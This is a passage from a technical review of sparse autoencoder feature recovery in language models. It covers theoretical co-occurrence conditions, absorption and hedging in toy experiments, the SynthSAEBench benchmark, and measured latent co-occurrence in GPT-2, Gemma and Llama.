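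The permitted τ is very small. Ma and colleagues require τ ≤ d^(−O(d)), with d on the order of (log σ)/ε. The benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so σ is at least 21. If ε = 0.1 and we ignore constants, d would be about 30 and τ could be at most about 10⁻⁴⁴. The hidden constants could change these figures greatly, but Barak and colleagues describe their own algorithm as efficient only asymptotically.

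Schramm and Steurer give a simpler algorithm that needs only fourth-order moments. They arrange the tensor's entries into a square matrix and remove the small eigenvalues, which eliminates most of the cross terms. One kind of cross term can remain because it is concentrated in a few large eigenvalues. They spread it out by rearranging the entries into a different square matrix, then eliminate it by removing the small eigenvalues again. When τ is below a fixed constant, the algorithm recovers 99% of the columns with an error that shrinks with τ.

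This method works only if the columns are linearly independent, which excludes superposition. The number of samples proven to be enough grows as the cube of the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 2,304 features, that is about 12 billion samples. Schramm and Steurer suspect that the square is enough, which would be about 5 million.

### A limit on cosine overlap

For features with fixed strengths, the co-occurrence condition is a limit on cosine overlap. If a feature fires at rate p, the scaling E[x_i^d] = 1 gives it a strength of p^(−1/d). For two features with rates p and q and joint rate r, the average in the condition is then

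E[x_i^(d/2)·x_j^(d/2)] = r·p^(−1/2)·q^(−1/2) = r/√(p·q).

In a strict hierarchy r = q, so τ must be at least √(q/p) for any d. In the running example this lower bound is 0.447. To meet a limit of τ = 0.01, the parent would have to fire 10,000 times as often as its child.

The clustering proofs limit lift instead, and a pair of features can meet one limit but not the other. Two independent features that each fire in 25% of samples have a lift of 1, but their cosine overlap is 0.25, which is too high if τ is small. Two features that each fire in 0.1% of samples, and together in 0.001%, have a lift of 10 but a cosine overlap of 0.01. Moment methods can therefore allow large lifts among rare features, but they can fail to cover common features, even independent ones.

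The condition is easier to meet when feature strengths vary. If each active feature's strength is drawn independently from a normal distribution, the average for d = 4 is a third of the cosine overlap, or 0.149 in the running example. Increasing d reduces this average further, but the permitted τ eventually falls faster.

Barak and colleagues use a stricter, formal definition in their proofs. It limits the average of every product of d coefficients that involves at least two features, including uneven splits such as x_parent²·x_child⁶ for d = 8. In a strict hierarchy with fixed strengths, the largest of these averages is (q/p)^(2/d). In the running example, this is 0.447 for d = 4 and 0.669 for d = 8, and it approaches 1 as d grows. Barak and colleagues show that the formal and informal versions agree up to a factor of d in the exponent of τ, which does not matter to them because τ is already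 exponentially small in d.

The formal definition also requires E[x_i^d′] to be the same for all features at every even d′ up to d, after a common rescaling. If each feature has a fixed strength when it fires and d is at least 4, all features must have the same strength and firing rate. A child that fires only when its parent does must therefore fire every time its parent does. Barak and colleagues say that their results allow the averages to differ by constant factors, but even then the child cannot be rare enough, relative to its parent, to satisfy τ ≤ n^(−δ) when n is large.

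### Where the peaks move in a hierarchy

The running example violates the co-occurrence condition for small τ, but fourth powers may still be useful. With random signs and perpendicular features, the result depends on the child's strength relative to the parent's. In the table, a and b are a direction's components along the parent and the child, and the parent has strength 1.

| Strength of the child | What the two features have in common | Average fourth power | Highest point |
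|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strength | 0.05 + 0.2a² | The parent |
| 1.50 | Average fourth power of the coefficient | 0.25 + 0.171a²b² | Halfway between parent and child |
| 2.24 | Mean square of the coefficient | 0.25 + b² | The child |

The middle row uses the scaling in the theorems at d = 4. For two features scaled this way, the average fourth power is proportional to 1 + (6τ − 2)a²b², where τ is their cosine overlap. The features are at the peaks only if τ is below 1/3, which in a strict hierarchy means the child fires less than a ninth as often as its parent. Above 1/3, the peaks are at the sum and the difference of the two directions. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan warn of a similar outcome for the method that weights samples by their similarity to a pair. If a set of features fires together most of the time, the weighted matrix can have one dominant direction along their sum.

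ICA first rescales the activations so that the mean square is the same in every direction, as in the last row. The highest point is then exactly the child, and the parent is the remaining perpendicular direction. So ICA can recover both features here even though their supports are strongly dependent. This depends on the rescaled features being perpendicular, which is impossible for all of them when there are more features than dimensions.

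### Subtracting samples does not restore cancellation

Non-negative coefficients violate the cancellation condition, and subtracting pairs of samples, as Barak and colleagues propose, does not repair this in a hierarchy. The average product of two coefficients after subtraction is

E[(x_i − x_i′)(x_j − x_j′)] = 2·E[x_i·x_j] − 2·E[x_i]·E[x_j],

because x and x′ come from independent samples. This is twice the covariance of the original coefficients, so it is zero only if they were uncorrelated. In the running example with strengths of 1, the correlation between the two coefficients is 0.397 both before and after the subtraction.

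Mutual exclusion violates the condition too, but only slightly when the features are rare. For exclusive features with rates of 0.01 and 0.002, the average product is −0.00004. Barak and colleagues say that non-zero averages are acceptable if they are small enough, with a limit that shrinks as a power of n. They leave open whether the cancellation condition is necessary. Ma and colleagues keep the condition, as do Schramm and Steurer.

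In the running example, the violation affects the peaks of the average fourth power. For differences between samples with strengths of 1, this average is 0.3a⁴ + 0.02b⁴ + 0.075(a + b)⁴. Its only peak in the plane, apart from the opposite direction, is about 23 degrees from the parent towards the child. ICA has a related problem because its uncorrelated components cannot both match coefficients whose correlation is 0.397.

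The differences still contain information about the child. If one sample contains both features and the other contains only the parent, the parent cancels and only the child remains. This happens in 2% of all differences, or about a fifth of those in which the child's coefficient is non-zero. The cancellation is exact only if the parent has the same strength in both samples.

### Perfect pairs and one-way implication

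Barak and colleagues justify their co-occurrence condition with the rotation argument, which shows that no method can recover two features that always fire together with independent, normally distributed strengths. For such a pair, the average fourth power is the same in every direction, and the average in the condition is exactly 1/3 for d = 4 and about 0.09 for d = 8. The permitted τ must therefore fall as d grows, or the theorem would cover features that no method can recover.

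Recovery can still be possible when τ is high. For example, if the two features always fire together, each with a strength of 1 or −1 chosen independently, τ is 1, but ICA can find both directions from the square that the samples form.

In a strict hierarchy, the child feature implies the parent but not the reverse, and this breaks the rotational symmetry. Suppose the strengths in the running example are normally distributed. Of every 250 samples with the parent, 200 contain only the parent and lie exactly on a line, which fixes the parent's direction. The other 50 also contain the child and form a round cloud in the plane of the two features.

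The samples alone do not determine the child's direction. Tilting it towards the parent's direction by an angle φ gives another dictionary that fits every sample, with the parent and child coefficients x_p and x_c replaced by x_p − x_c·tan φ and x_c/cos φ. If the original coefficients are uncorrelated in the samples that contain both features, the new ones have a correlation of −sin φ there. Assuming that the true coefficients are uncorrelated in these samples therefore determines the child's direction, because any tilt would make them correlated. Without this assumption, the data are equally compatible with a tilt of 45 degrees and a correlation of −0.71.

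With non-negative coefficients, the corresponding assumption concerns the parent's strength when the child is present. Suppose all strengths are 1, and a method assigns the parent a strength of t in the samples that contain both features. The direction left for the child is then (1 − t) times the parent direction plus the true child direction. With t = 1, this is the true child direction. With t = 0.5, it tilts about 27 degrees towards the parent, and with t = 0, it is the merged direction that an SAE learns in absorption.

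Assuming that the parent is equally strong with and without the child gives t = 1, whereas minimising the number of active features gives t = 0. However, the language model may not satisfy the equal-strength assumption. If it represented "starts with S" at only 80% of its usual strength on the token "short", a method that assumed full strength would tilt its estimate of the child's direction about 11 degrees away from the parent.

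## Experiments with known features: absorption and hedging

Most recovery proofs do not cover sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so researchers test SAEs on artificial activations. They choose the feature directions and which features are active in each sample, so they can compare every latent with the true features. When the features form a strict hierarchy, SAEs fail to recover them correctly, even in the simplest setting. In some tests, milder correlations do not impair recovery as long as the SAE has a latent for every feature.

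### The four-feature experiment

The running example of a parent and its child comes from one of these tests. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues chose four perpendicular unit vectors in 50 dimensions as the features, so there was no superposition. Feature 0 fired in 25% of activations and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each, always with a strength of 1. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million activations. The loss was the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty of 0.00003 times the sum of the latents' activations.

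When all four features fired independently, each latent matched one feature in both the encoder and the decoder. The researchers then made feature 1 fire only when feature 0 fired, keeping feature 1's overall rate at 5%. The SAE still recovered features 2 and 3 perfectly. The latent for feature 1 fired at the right times, but its decoder column was now the sum of features 0 and 1. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder column, but its encoder gained a negative component along feature 1, which switched the latent off whenever feature 1 fired.

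This error is easy to overlook because the parent's decoder column is exactly right. But the latent fails to detect the parent whenever the child is also present, which happens in one in five of the parent's occurrences.

### Why the loss prefers the absorbed dictionary

The true dictionary and the absorbed one both reconstruct every activation perfectly, so only the penalty distinguishes them. The table leaves out features 2 and 3, which add the same penalty under both dictionaries.

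| | True dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone (20% of activations) | Parent latent at 1 | Parent latent at 1 |
| Parent and child (5%) | Both latents at 1 | Merged latent at √2 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Average number of active latents (L0) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average sum of activations (L1) | 0.30 | 0.271 |

The merged column has a length of 1, like the others, so its latent needs an activation of √2 to reproduce the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors. This is less than the total activation of 2 in the true dictionary. The average L1 is 0.20 + 0.05 × √2, or about 0.271.

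For this pair of features, no dictionary has fewer active latents or a smaller sum of latent activations than the absorbed one. Any nonzero activation vector needs at least one active latent. If all columns have length 1, the latents' activations must also add up to at least the length of the vector they reconstruct, by the triangle inequality. The absorbed dictionary reaches both limits in every sample. The sparsest dictionary is therefore not the true one, and a better optimiser, more data or longer training would not lead to the true features.

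Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues also prove, for any perpendicular pair in a strict hierarchy, that the loss falls steadily on the way from the true dictionary to the absorbed one. They describe the intermediate stages by a number δ between 0 and 1. The parent latent's encoder is the parent direction minus δ times the child direction, and the child latent's decoder is the child direction plus δ times the parent direction. In samples with both features, the parent latent then has an activation of 1 − δ and the child latent an activation of 1. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, and the average L1 is

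P(both)·(2 − δ) + P(parent alone).

In the running example this falls from 0.30 to 0.25. It ends below 0.271 because the proof allows the merged column to grow to a length of √2. If the columns keep a length of 1, the sum of activations in samples with both features is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls throughout, from 2 to about 1.41. The loss starts to fall as soon as δ rises above zero, so the true dictionary is not a local minimum, and gradient descent would move away from it even if training started there. The proof covers only this family of weights, so it does not show where training ends.

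Absorption does not occur when the features are independent, because the child often fires without the parent. In the independent version of the experiment, 3.75% of activations contain feature 1 without feature 0. A dictionary with only the parent and the merged column cannot reconstruct these activations, because that would require subtracting the parent from the merged column, and latents cannot have negative activations. The squared error in these samples is at least 0.5, which adds about 0.019 to the average loss, whereas the smaller activations would reduce the penalty by less than a millionth.

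This protection depends on the SAE having no spare latents. An extra latent for the sum of two independent features would reduce the number of active latents by one whenever both features fire. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) mentions an example from Demian Till, in which an SAE has a "red triangle" latent in addition to "red" and "triangle". Independent supports therefore do not guarantee that the sparsest dictionary is the true one.

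### Varying strengths, exceptions and fixed budgets

Fixed strengths make absorption unusually easy, because the merged latent can add the parent in exactly the right amount. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a parent whose strength varied around 1. The child's latent still absorbed part of the parent, about 0.78 of its usual strength. When parent and child both had a strength of 1, the parent latent fired weakly, at 0.22, and supplied the rest. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, the parent latent did not fire. The researchers call this partial absorption. A detector that counts any activation of the parent latent above zero would still find the parent in most of these samples, but the activation would be far below the parent's actual strength.

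They found a weaker version of the same pattern in their soft hierarchy, where 5% of the child's firings occurred without the parent. When both features were present, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1. The child latent's column contained about a third as much of the parent feature as of the child feature. When the child fired alone, the SAE therefore added about 0.3 of the parent, which produced a squared error of about 0.1.

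The loss explains this result less well than it explains absorption in the strict case. If the child fires in 5% of activations, it fires alone in 0.25% of them, so partial absorption adds about 0.00025 to the average squared error. It also reduces the average L1 by about 0.013, so it lowers the loss only if the penalty coefficient is above roughly 0.02, about 600 times the coefficient in the main experiment. With the main experiment's coefficient, the best solution would have been almost exactly the true dictionary, and training must have stopped before reaching it. Better optimisation could then have helped, unlike in the strict hierarchy.

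Absorption also occurs without an L1 penalty. A BatchTopK SAE instead keeps only the largest latent activations across a batch, so that an average of k latents are active per sample. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues tested one on 12 perpendicular features. The parent fired with probability 0.4, the child with probability 0.6 when the parent did, and the other ten features independently with probability 0.15. They set k to 2 and again found clear absorption.

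The budget of 2 explains this outcome. On average 0.4 + 0.24 + 1.5 = 2.14 features were active, so the true dictionary could not reconstruct everything. The absorbed dictionary needs only 1.90 latents on average, because it never uses separate latents for parent and child. With a budget comfortably above 2.14, both dictionaries could reconstruct the activations perfectly, and the loss would no longer favour absorption. However, the researchers note that SAEs in such small models do not learn the correct features if the budget k is too large.

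### Hedging: too few latents for correlated features

These experiments gave the SAE one latent per feature. In language models, the number of features is unknown, and Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso consider it almost certain that SAEs have too few latents. They studied the consequences with the smallest example, an SAE with a single latent and data with two perpendicular features, each with a strength of 1. Feature 1 fired in 25% of activations, and they varied how often feature 2 fired with and without it.

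| Relation | Rate of feature 2 when feature 1 is on | Rate when feature 1 is off | Lift | Part of feature 2 in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | None |
| Strict hierarchy | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | Positive |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | Positive with a weak penalty, none with a strong one |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.57 | Negative |

Ideally, the latent would represent only feature 1, and it did when the features were independent. In the other cases, it mixed in part of feature 2, an effect the researchers call hedging.

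A short calculation explains the signs. Suppose the latent fires at a fixed strength whenever feature 1 is present. When the latent is off, the SAE can output only its decoder bias, a constant vector, and the error is smallest if the bias contains the average amount of feature 2 in those samples. When the latent is on, its column has to supply feature 1 and any change in the average amount of feature 2. The best column is therefore

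feature 1 + [P(2 on, given 1 on) − P(2 on, given 1 off)] × feature 2.

The difference in brackets is zero under independence, 0.2 in the hierarchy, 0.1 for the positive correlation and −0.1 for the negative one. In the independent experiment, the bias also matched the prediction, containing feature 2 at a strength of 0.2.

In the hierarchy, the child's component in the latent was about a quarter of the parent's. This is slightly more than 0.2, the best ratio for a latent that fires at a fixed strength, because the latent can reduce the error further by firing more strongly when the child is present. The best direction then tilts about 13 degrees from the parent towards the child, a child-to-parent ratio of 0.24, and matches the direction that the clustering algorithm of Arora and colleagues would produce for the parent. It has an average squared error of about 0.038, compared with 0.05 for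 a perfect parent latent.

The latent tilts further toward the child feature when the child accompanies the parent more often. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso calculated the loss for every mixture of two hierarchical features. The latent with the lowest loss lies about 17 degrees from the parent if the child is present in a quarter of the parent's samples, and about 40 degrees if it is present in three quarters. At 45 degrees, the latent would represent the two features equally. Increasing the L1 penalty did not remove the mixture, because a latent that includes some of the child fires no more often than one that represents only the parent.

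A strong penalty removed hedging when the features had a mild positive correlation. In that case, feature 2 often fires alone, and a latent that includes part of feature 2 would also fire on some of those samples, which increases the penalty. When the features are negatively correlated, hedging gives the latent a negative component, which never makes it fire more often, so a stronger penalty had no effect.

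When Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAE a second latent, it recovered both features perfectly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated. In both cases the dependent supports violate the independence assumption, but they do not make this algorithm fail. Hierarchy differs because the child feature never, or almost never, fires without its parent.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
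| Source | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Required relation | A hierarchy, possibly with exceptions | Any correlation |
| Latents available | One for each of the two features | Too few for both |
| Effect on the parent's encoder | Negative component of the child | Positive component of the child |
| Effect on the parent's decoder | None | Positive component of the child |
| Effect of more latents | Worse | Better |

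The last row implies that changing an SAE's width alone cannot solve both absorption and leaks in a hierarchy. An SAE with few latents has little absorption, because many children have no latent that could absorb the parent, but these children leak into the latents that do exist. Adding latents removes the leaks but creates opportunities for absorption.

### Looking for hedging in language models

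The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tested for hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents, and trained it on another 250 million. For comparison, they also continued training the original SAE on the same tokens without adding latents. If an old latent had mixed in part of a feature that a new latent then learned, the old latent's decoder column should lose that part. They compared decoders because a new absorbing latent would change the parent's encoder but not its decoder.

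Their measure, hedging degree, is based on the change in each old column between the original SAE and the extended one. It is the size of this change within the space spanned by the new columns, minus its size within the space spanned by 64 random directions, averaged over all old latents. The researchers tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2b, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. Hedging degree was much higher at 4,096 latents and below, and it stayed above zero even at the largest width. The number of active latents and the model layer mattered much less.

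These results fit the toy model, but the measure would probably fall with width in any case. Adding 64 latents enlarges an SAE of 128 latents by half and one of 65,536 latents by 0.1%. If each new latent disturbed the same number of old ones, the average over all old latents would be far smaller in the wider SAE. The comparison with random directions may also be too lenient, because activations vary more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and any ordinary drift in the old ones may concentrate in the high-variance directions.

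One example gives more direct evidence. The researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent learned to fire on references to CSS style sheets in web page code. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute mainly used to link style sheets. Style sheets are one kind of file that "rel" can link, so the old latent plausibly corresponds to a parent feature and the new one to its child.

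### A benchmark with 16,384 features

An experiment with two or four features does not show how much these errors matter when thousands of features overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, SynthSAEBench, tests SAEs at that scale. Its generator creates two kinds of dependence, one after the other.

The first is a set of weak correlations between features, which the benchmark produces with a Gaussian copula. For each sample, the generator draws one normally distributed number per feature, and 25 shared random factors make these numbers slightly correlated. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold based on its intended firing rate, which is about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean for a rate of 1%. The researchers can therefore set the firing rates and the correlations separately.

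The second kind of dependence comes from a hierarchy of 128 trees. Each has a root and three levels below it, with four children per parent. The trees contain 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 belong to no tree. The generator deletes a child if its parent is off, and if several children of one parent would fire, it keeps only one at random. It raises the initial firing probabilities to compensate for these deletions. It also multiplies a child's strength by the ratio of the parent's strength to the parent's average strength, so "golden retriever" is stronger when "dog" is stronger. On average, 34 features are active.

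The two kinds of dependence differ greatly in size. With the standard settings, the underlying normal variables have correlations of about 0.05 or -0.05. For two features that each fire in 1% of samples, a positive correlation of this size raises the lift from 1 to about 1.4, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.7. A child feature whose parent fires in 1% of samples has a lift of 100 with that parent.

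Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million samples. They measured recovery in two ways. First, they matched each latent to a different true feature and averaged the cosine similarity between the decoder columns and their matched features. Second, they computed the F1 score of each latent as a detector for its closest feature. F1 combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires), and a perfect detector scores 1.

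- Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, recovered the features best by both measures. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly.
- Matching pursuit SAEs, which select one latent at a time and subtract its contribution before selecting the next, had the best reconstruction but poor recovery.
- BatchTopK SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, which silence a latent below a learned threshold, performed almost identically. In a variant of the benchmark with a deeper hierarchy, they fell between the other two types.
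- Standard SAEs with an L1 penalty did poorly on every measure in that variant.

Good reconstruction is no evidence that an SAE has found the true features. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, which increases the overlap between feature directions, matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better but recovered the true features less well.

Linear classifiers trained on the correct labels to detect the 4,096 most frequent features reached an average F1 of 0.974. The SAEs' lower scores therefore do not mean that the activations lack the information needed to detect the features. The comparison is not exact, because the SAE scores average over whichever features the latents match best. It also doesn't show that any method could find the features without labels, since a classifier with labels doesn't have to choose between alternative dictionaries.

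### Separating the effects of correlation and hierarchy

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength of the weak correlations while leaving the hierarchy in place. Stronger correlations slightly lowered F1 and improved reconstruction for most SAE types, which is consistent with hedging. The effect on decoder column directions was mixed. Changing the number of shared factors made almost no difference.

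This test covers only a narrow range of correlations, so the small effect is little evidence about strong ones. The nominal scale runs from 0 to 0.25, with 0.1 as the standard setting, but the generator shrinks all correlations if the shared factors would account for more than 99% of any feature's variance. With 25 factors and 16,384 features, this should happen at a scale of roughly 0.13. The typical correlation then stays at about 0.08, and the lift for features with a rate of 1% rises only to about 1.7.

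The deeper version of the hierarchy has six levels below the root and two children per parent, and it includes nearly all the features. The SAE types ranked in broadly the same order under this hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that hierarchy and superposition outweigh the weak correlations, but they report no run without a hierarchy. Every SAE also had only one latent for every four features, so hedging would have occurred with correlations alone. The results therefore do not show how much hierarchy, correlation, superposition and insufficient width each contribute to the gap between 0.88 and a perfect score.

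More surprisingly, when feature strengths varied more, the SAEs' decoder columns matched the true features better, but F1 fell because weak firings were hard to distinguish from the overlap of other features. The recovery proofs mainly concern finding a feature's direction, which is a separate task from detecting the feature in individual samples.

Several patterns in the benchmark also appear in SAEs trained on language models, including the strong recovery and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as evidence that the benchmark's results carry over to language models. The agreement makes the benchmark more useful for comparing SAE designs, but a generator with different correlations might produce the same ranking. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features, how much correlation or how much hierarchy the benchmark should have. Such an experiment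 can establish how an SAE behaves on a given distribution, but not that real activations follow that distribution.

### Features whose directions depend on co-occurrence

SynthSAEBench generates feature directions at random and then makes them as close to perpendicular as possible, regardless of which features fire together. A trained network might arrange them differently. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, using co-occurrence patterns from real text and a small network that learns the directions.

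The vocabulary is the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words such as prepositions. Each sample is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network compresses the list into fewer dimensions, for example 1,000, and then reconstructs it. The compressed vector is y = Ax, where x is the list and each column of A is the direction the network assigns to one word. The true features are therefore known, and their supports have the same dependence as word occurrences in real text.

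The network reconstructs word i by applying a ReLU to

|A_i|²·x_i + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨A_i, A_j⟩·x_j + b_i,

where b_i is a constant. The sum over the other words is called interference. If words occurred independently, it would be noise, and nearly perpendicular columns would keep it small. But if "December" often accompanies "Christmas", a positive inner product between their columns adds useful evidence for "Christmas". A negative b_i and the ReLU can suppress the reconstruction of "Christmas" when "December" appears without it.

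The words associated with the Beatles depend heavily on this effect. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network hardly reconstructed it. In ordinary samples, the network's reconstruction explained more than half of the variation in whether the word was present. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the samples that contained "Beatles".

Sharing directions also allows smaller weights. A network that gives each of 10,000 words its own column of length 1 has a total squared length of 10,000. If the patterns of co-occurrence fit into 1,000 dimensions, a projection onto those dimensions has a total of only 1,000. Prieto and colleagues accordingly found that related words clustered more when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. The clusters weakened with more dimensions and no such penalty. In an experiment with 12 features, the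 columns became perpendicular once there was one dimension per feature.

The names of the months formed a circle in the two directions along which their columns varied most, with neighbouring months close together. No two of their columns were perpendicular. If twelve directions were evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours would have an inner product of 0.87. The months' columns also extend into other dimensions, which can make their inner products smaller. The incoherence condition of Arora and colleagues limits inner products to about 0.22 in 1,000 dimensions, if their μ equals the natural logarithm of n and we ignore constants.

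The proofs assume incoherence and weak dependence separately, but here a violation of one leads to a violation of the other, because the words that occur together most often also tend to have the most similar directions. This would add a problem for the clustering algorithms, because if two unit-length columns have an inner product above 1/2, an edge joins a sample with only the first feature to a sample with only the second, although they share no feature. If the true dictionary contains pairs as similar as the two columns of the absorbed dictionary, whose inner product is 0.71, incoherence is also no longer a reason to reject the absorbed dictionary.

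The theorem of Barak and colleagues instead limits the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, so it is less sensitive to a small group of this kind. Twelve directions spaced evenly on a circle produce an eigenvalue of 6, compared with at least 21 for the dictionary of SynthSAEBench. A large cluster is a bigger problem because 200 columns with inner products of 0.3 produce an eigenvalue of about 61. The conditions on co-occurrence would remain an obstacle even if the eigenvalue were small.

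It is uncertain how far this arrangement extends to language models. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles in a small transformer, but they trained it to report which words had already appeared, a task that rewards representing co-occurrence. Li, Michaud and colleagues found that SAE latents that fire together in a real language model are more likely to have similar directions. The true features may share directions, but absorption and hedging would produce the same result, because they mix correlated features into each other's latents even when the true features are perpendicular.

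A circle or cluster can also arise without co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to determine the relative positions of pairs of American cities, using data in which no two cities were correlated. The network's internal representation still contained a map, because the task required the cities' coordinates. A circle of months in a language model could likewise reflect calendar calculations rather than how often "January" and "February" appear together.

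## Measured co-occurrence among latents in language models

Researchers can count how often two latents of an SAE fire together on real text, but not how often two features do. A minority of latents fire together far more often than independence predicts, and wider SAEs have fewer such latents. These counts suggest that the independence assumption is nearly right for most features, but the evidence is weak because SAE training itself changes which latents fire together.

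### Counts on single tokens

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often latents fired together on the same token in seven SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 49,152 latents each. They treated a latent in these SAEs as active only if its activation exceeded 1.5. They also studied Gemma-2-2b, using SAEs from Gemma Scope.

The rates at which pairs of latents fired together varied more than the products of their separate firing rates, which are the rates expected if latents fire independently. Many pairs fired together less often than expected and some more often, and the latter pairs became less common as the SAEs got wider.

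Part of this pattern follows from the number of latents active at once. In GPT-2 Small, that number levelled off at about 30 per token as width increased, and 30 latents form 435 pairs. If exactly 30 latents fired on every token, the average joint rate over all pairs would be the same whether or not the latents were dependent, so an excess in some pairs would require a shortfall in others. The average would fall steeply with width, because the number of possible pairs grows while the number of active pairs doesn't. In about 2 million tokens, the sample size Clarke and colleagues describe, an average pair would fire together roughly 3,000 times in the narrowest SAE and 0.7 times in the widest. At the largest width, a sample of this size can reveal strong clusters but can't show that a typical pair is independent.

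Clarke and colleagues conclude that most latents are independent and that a small fraction form clusters. To find the clusters, they connected latents by their Jaccard overlap and removed weak connections until the largest connected group had at most 200 latents. They counted latents with no remaining connections as isolated. Wider SAEs had smaller clusters and a smaller share of latents in clusters.

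An isolated latent may still be statistically dependent on others. The cut-off depends on the size of the largest group, not on lift, and Jaccard overlap gives little weight to hierarchies. Clarke and colleagues chose this measure partly to discount pairs in which one latent fires wherever the other does. If a parent latent fires on 10% of tokens and its child on 0.1%, always with the parent, their lift is 10 but their Jaccard overlap is only 0.01, so a search of this kind could classify both as isolated.

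The published results are mostly distributions over all pairs, so they do not give the lift of a particular pair. But a Jaccard overlap of J implies a cosine overlap of at least 2J/(1 + J), so a Jaccard overlap of 0.2 implies a cosine overlap of at least 0.33. Chen and colleagues put the critical level of co-occurrence for their SAE training method at one over the square root of the number of features. In their simulations, a clear sign of successful recovery appeared only below that level. For 16,384 features, the level is about 0.008 on the cosine-overlap scale, and a Jaccard overlap of 0.004 is enough to reach it.

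### Composition and ambiguity

Clarke and colleagues examined individual clusters and found two common reasons for joint firing. One is composition, in which each latent contributes part of the description. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, seven latents each fire on tokens for a different day of the week. An eighth fires alongside the latent for that day when the token has no leading space. The day and the missing space are separate properties of the token, so the two latents plausibly fire together because both features are present.

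A cluster in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b fires on the word "of" in expressions of quantity, with one latent for "some of" and another for "all of". Both fire on "most of". Their relative strengths shift gradually, with the "some of" latent stronger on "many of" and the "all of" latent stronger on "almost all of". This cluster is harder to interpret because the pattern could come from two features combining or from two latents covering different parts of a single scale of quantity.

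Latents can also fire together because the text is ambiguous. Five latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small distinguish uses of "how", such as asking a question in "How did you guys meet?" and expressing degree in "how difficult this issue is". Several of them fire on a phrase like "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that such joint firing could measure the model's uncertainty. If the model does represent both readings at once, features with mutually exclusive meanings can be active together.

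### Tokens and documents

Other studies count joint firings over longer stretches of text. Li and colleagues counted them within 256-token blocks from 50,000 documents, using a Gemma-2-2b SAE with about 16,000 latents, of which an average of 41 fire on each token. When they grouped the latents by phi coefficient, one group was most active on code and mathematics and the rest on ordinary English.

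In one test, the agreement between these groups and the latents' directions was 954 standard deviations above the result for shuffled labels, and in another it was 74 above the result for random directions. These results rule out coincidence, but they do not measure how strongly any two latents depend on each other.

Long blocks lower the maximum possible lift. A latent that fires on 41 out of every 16,384 tokens, independently on each token, would fire in 47% of blocks. Two such latents could have a lift of up to 400 on single tokens, but at most 2.1 in blocks. Real latents fire in bursts, so they fire in fewer blocks and their maximum lift is higher.

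Suppose a tenth of all text is code, and two latents each fire on 10% of the tokens in code and nowhere else. Both will then fire in almost every block of code, whether or not they ever fire on the same token.

| | Lift | Cosine overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 256 tokens | 10 | 1 |
| Single tokens, if the latents are independent within code | 10 | 0.1 |
| Single tokens, if they never fire on the same token | 0 | 0 |

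Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B and recorded whether each latent fired anywhere in a document. They measured co-occurrence with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which is the logarithm of the lift divided by −log r, where r is the fraction of documents in which both latents fire. NPMI is 0 if the latents fire independently and 1 if neither ever fires in a document without the other.

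A pair of latents counted as surprising if it had an NPMI above 0.6 but dissimilar descriptions. In 5,000 internet comments, latents for offensive language co-occurred with latents for race, gender and religion. In 5,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text, latents for questions and answers co-occurred with latents for software, because the collection contains many pages from programming forums.

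These values can be converted if the joint rate r is known, since lift equals r^(−NPMI) and cosine overlap equals r^((1−NPMI)/2). At an NPMI of 0.6, a pair that occurs in 1% of documents has a lift of 16 and a cosine overlap of 0.40. If the pair occurs in 0.1% of documents, the lift is 63 and the cosine overlap is 0.25.

To check the pairs, Jiang and colleagues used a language model to label which documents contained each property. In these labels, the selected pairs were generally more correlated than pairs found by the comparison methods. This is good evidence that the properties themselves depend on each other across documents, but it doesn't show how common such dependence is, because the search keeps only extreme pairs. The search also discards pairs with similar descriptions, such as "dog" and "pet", which probably removes many hierarchies.

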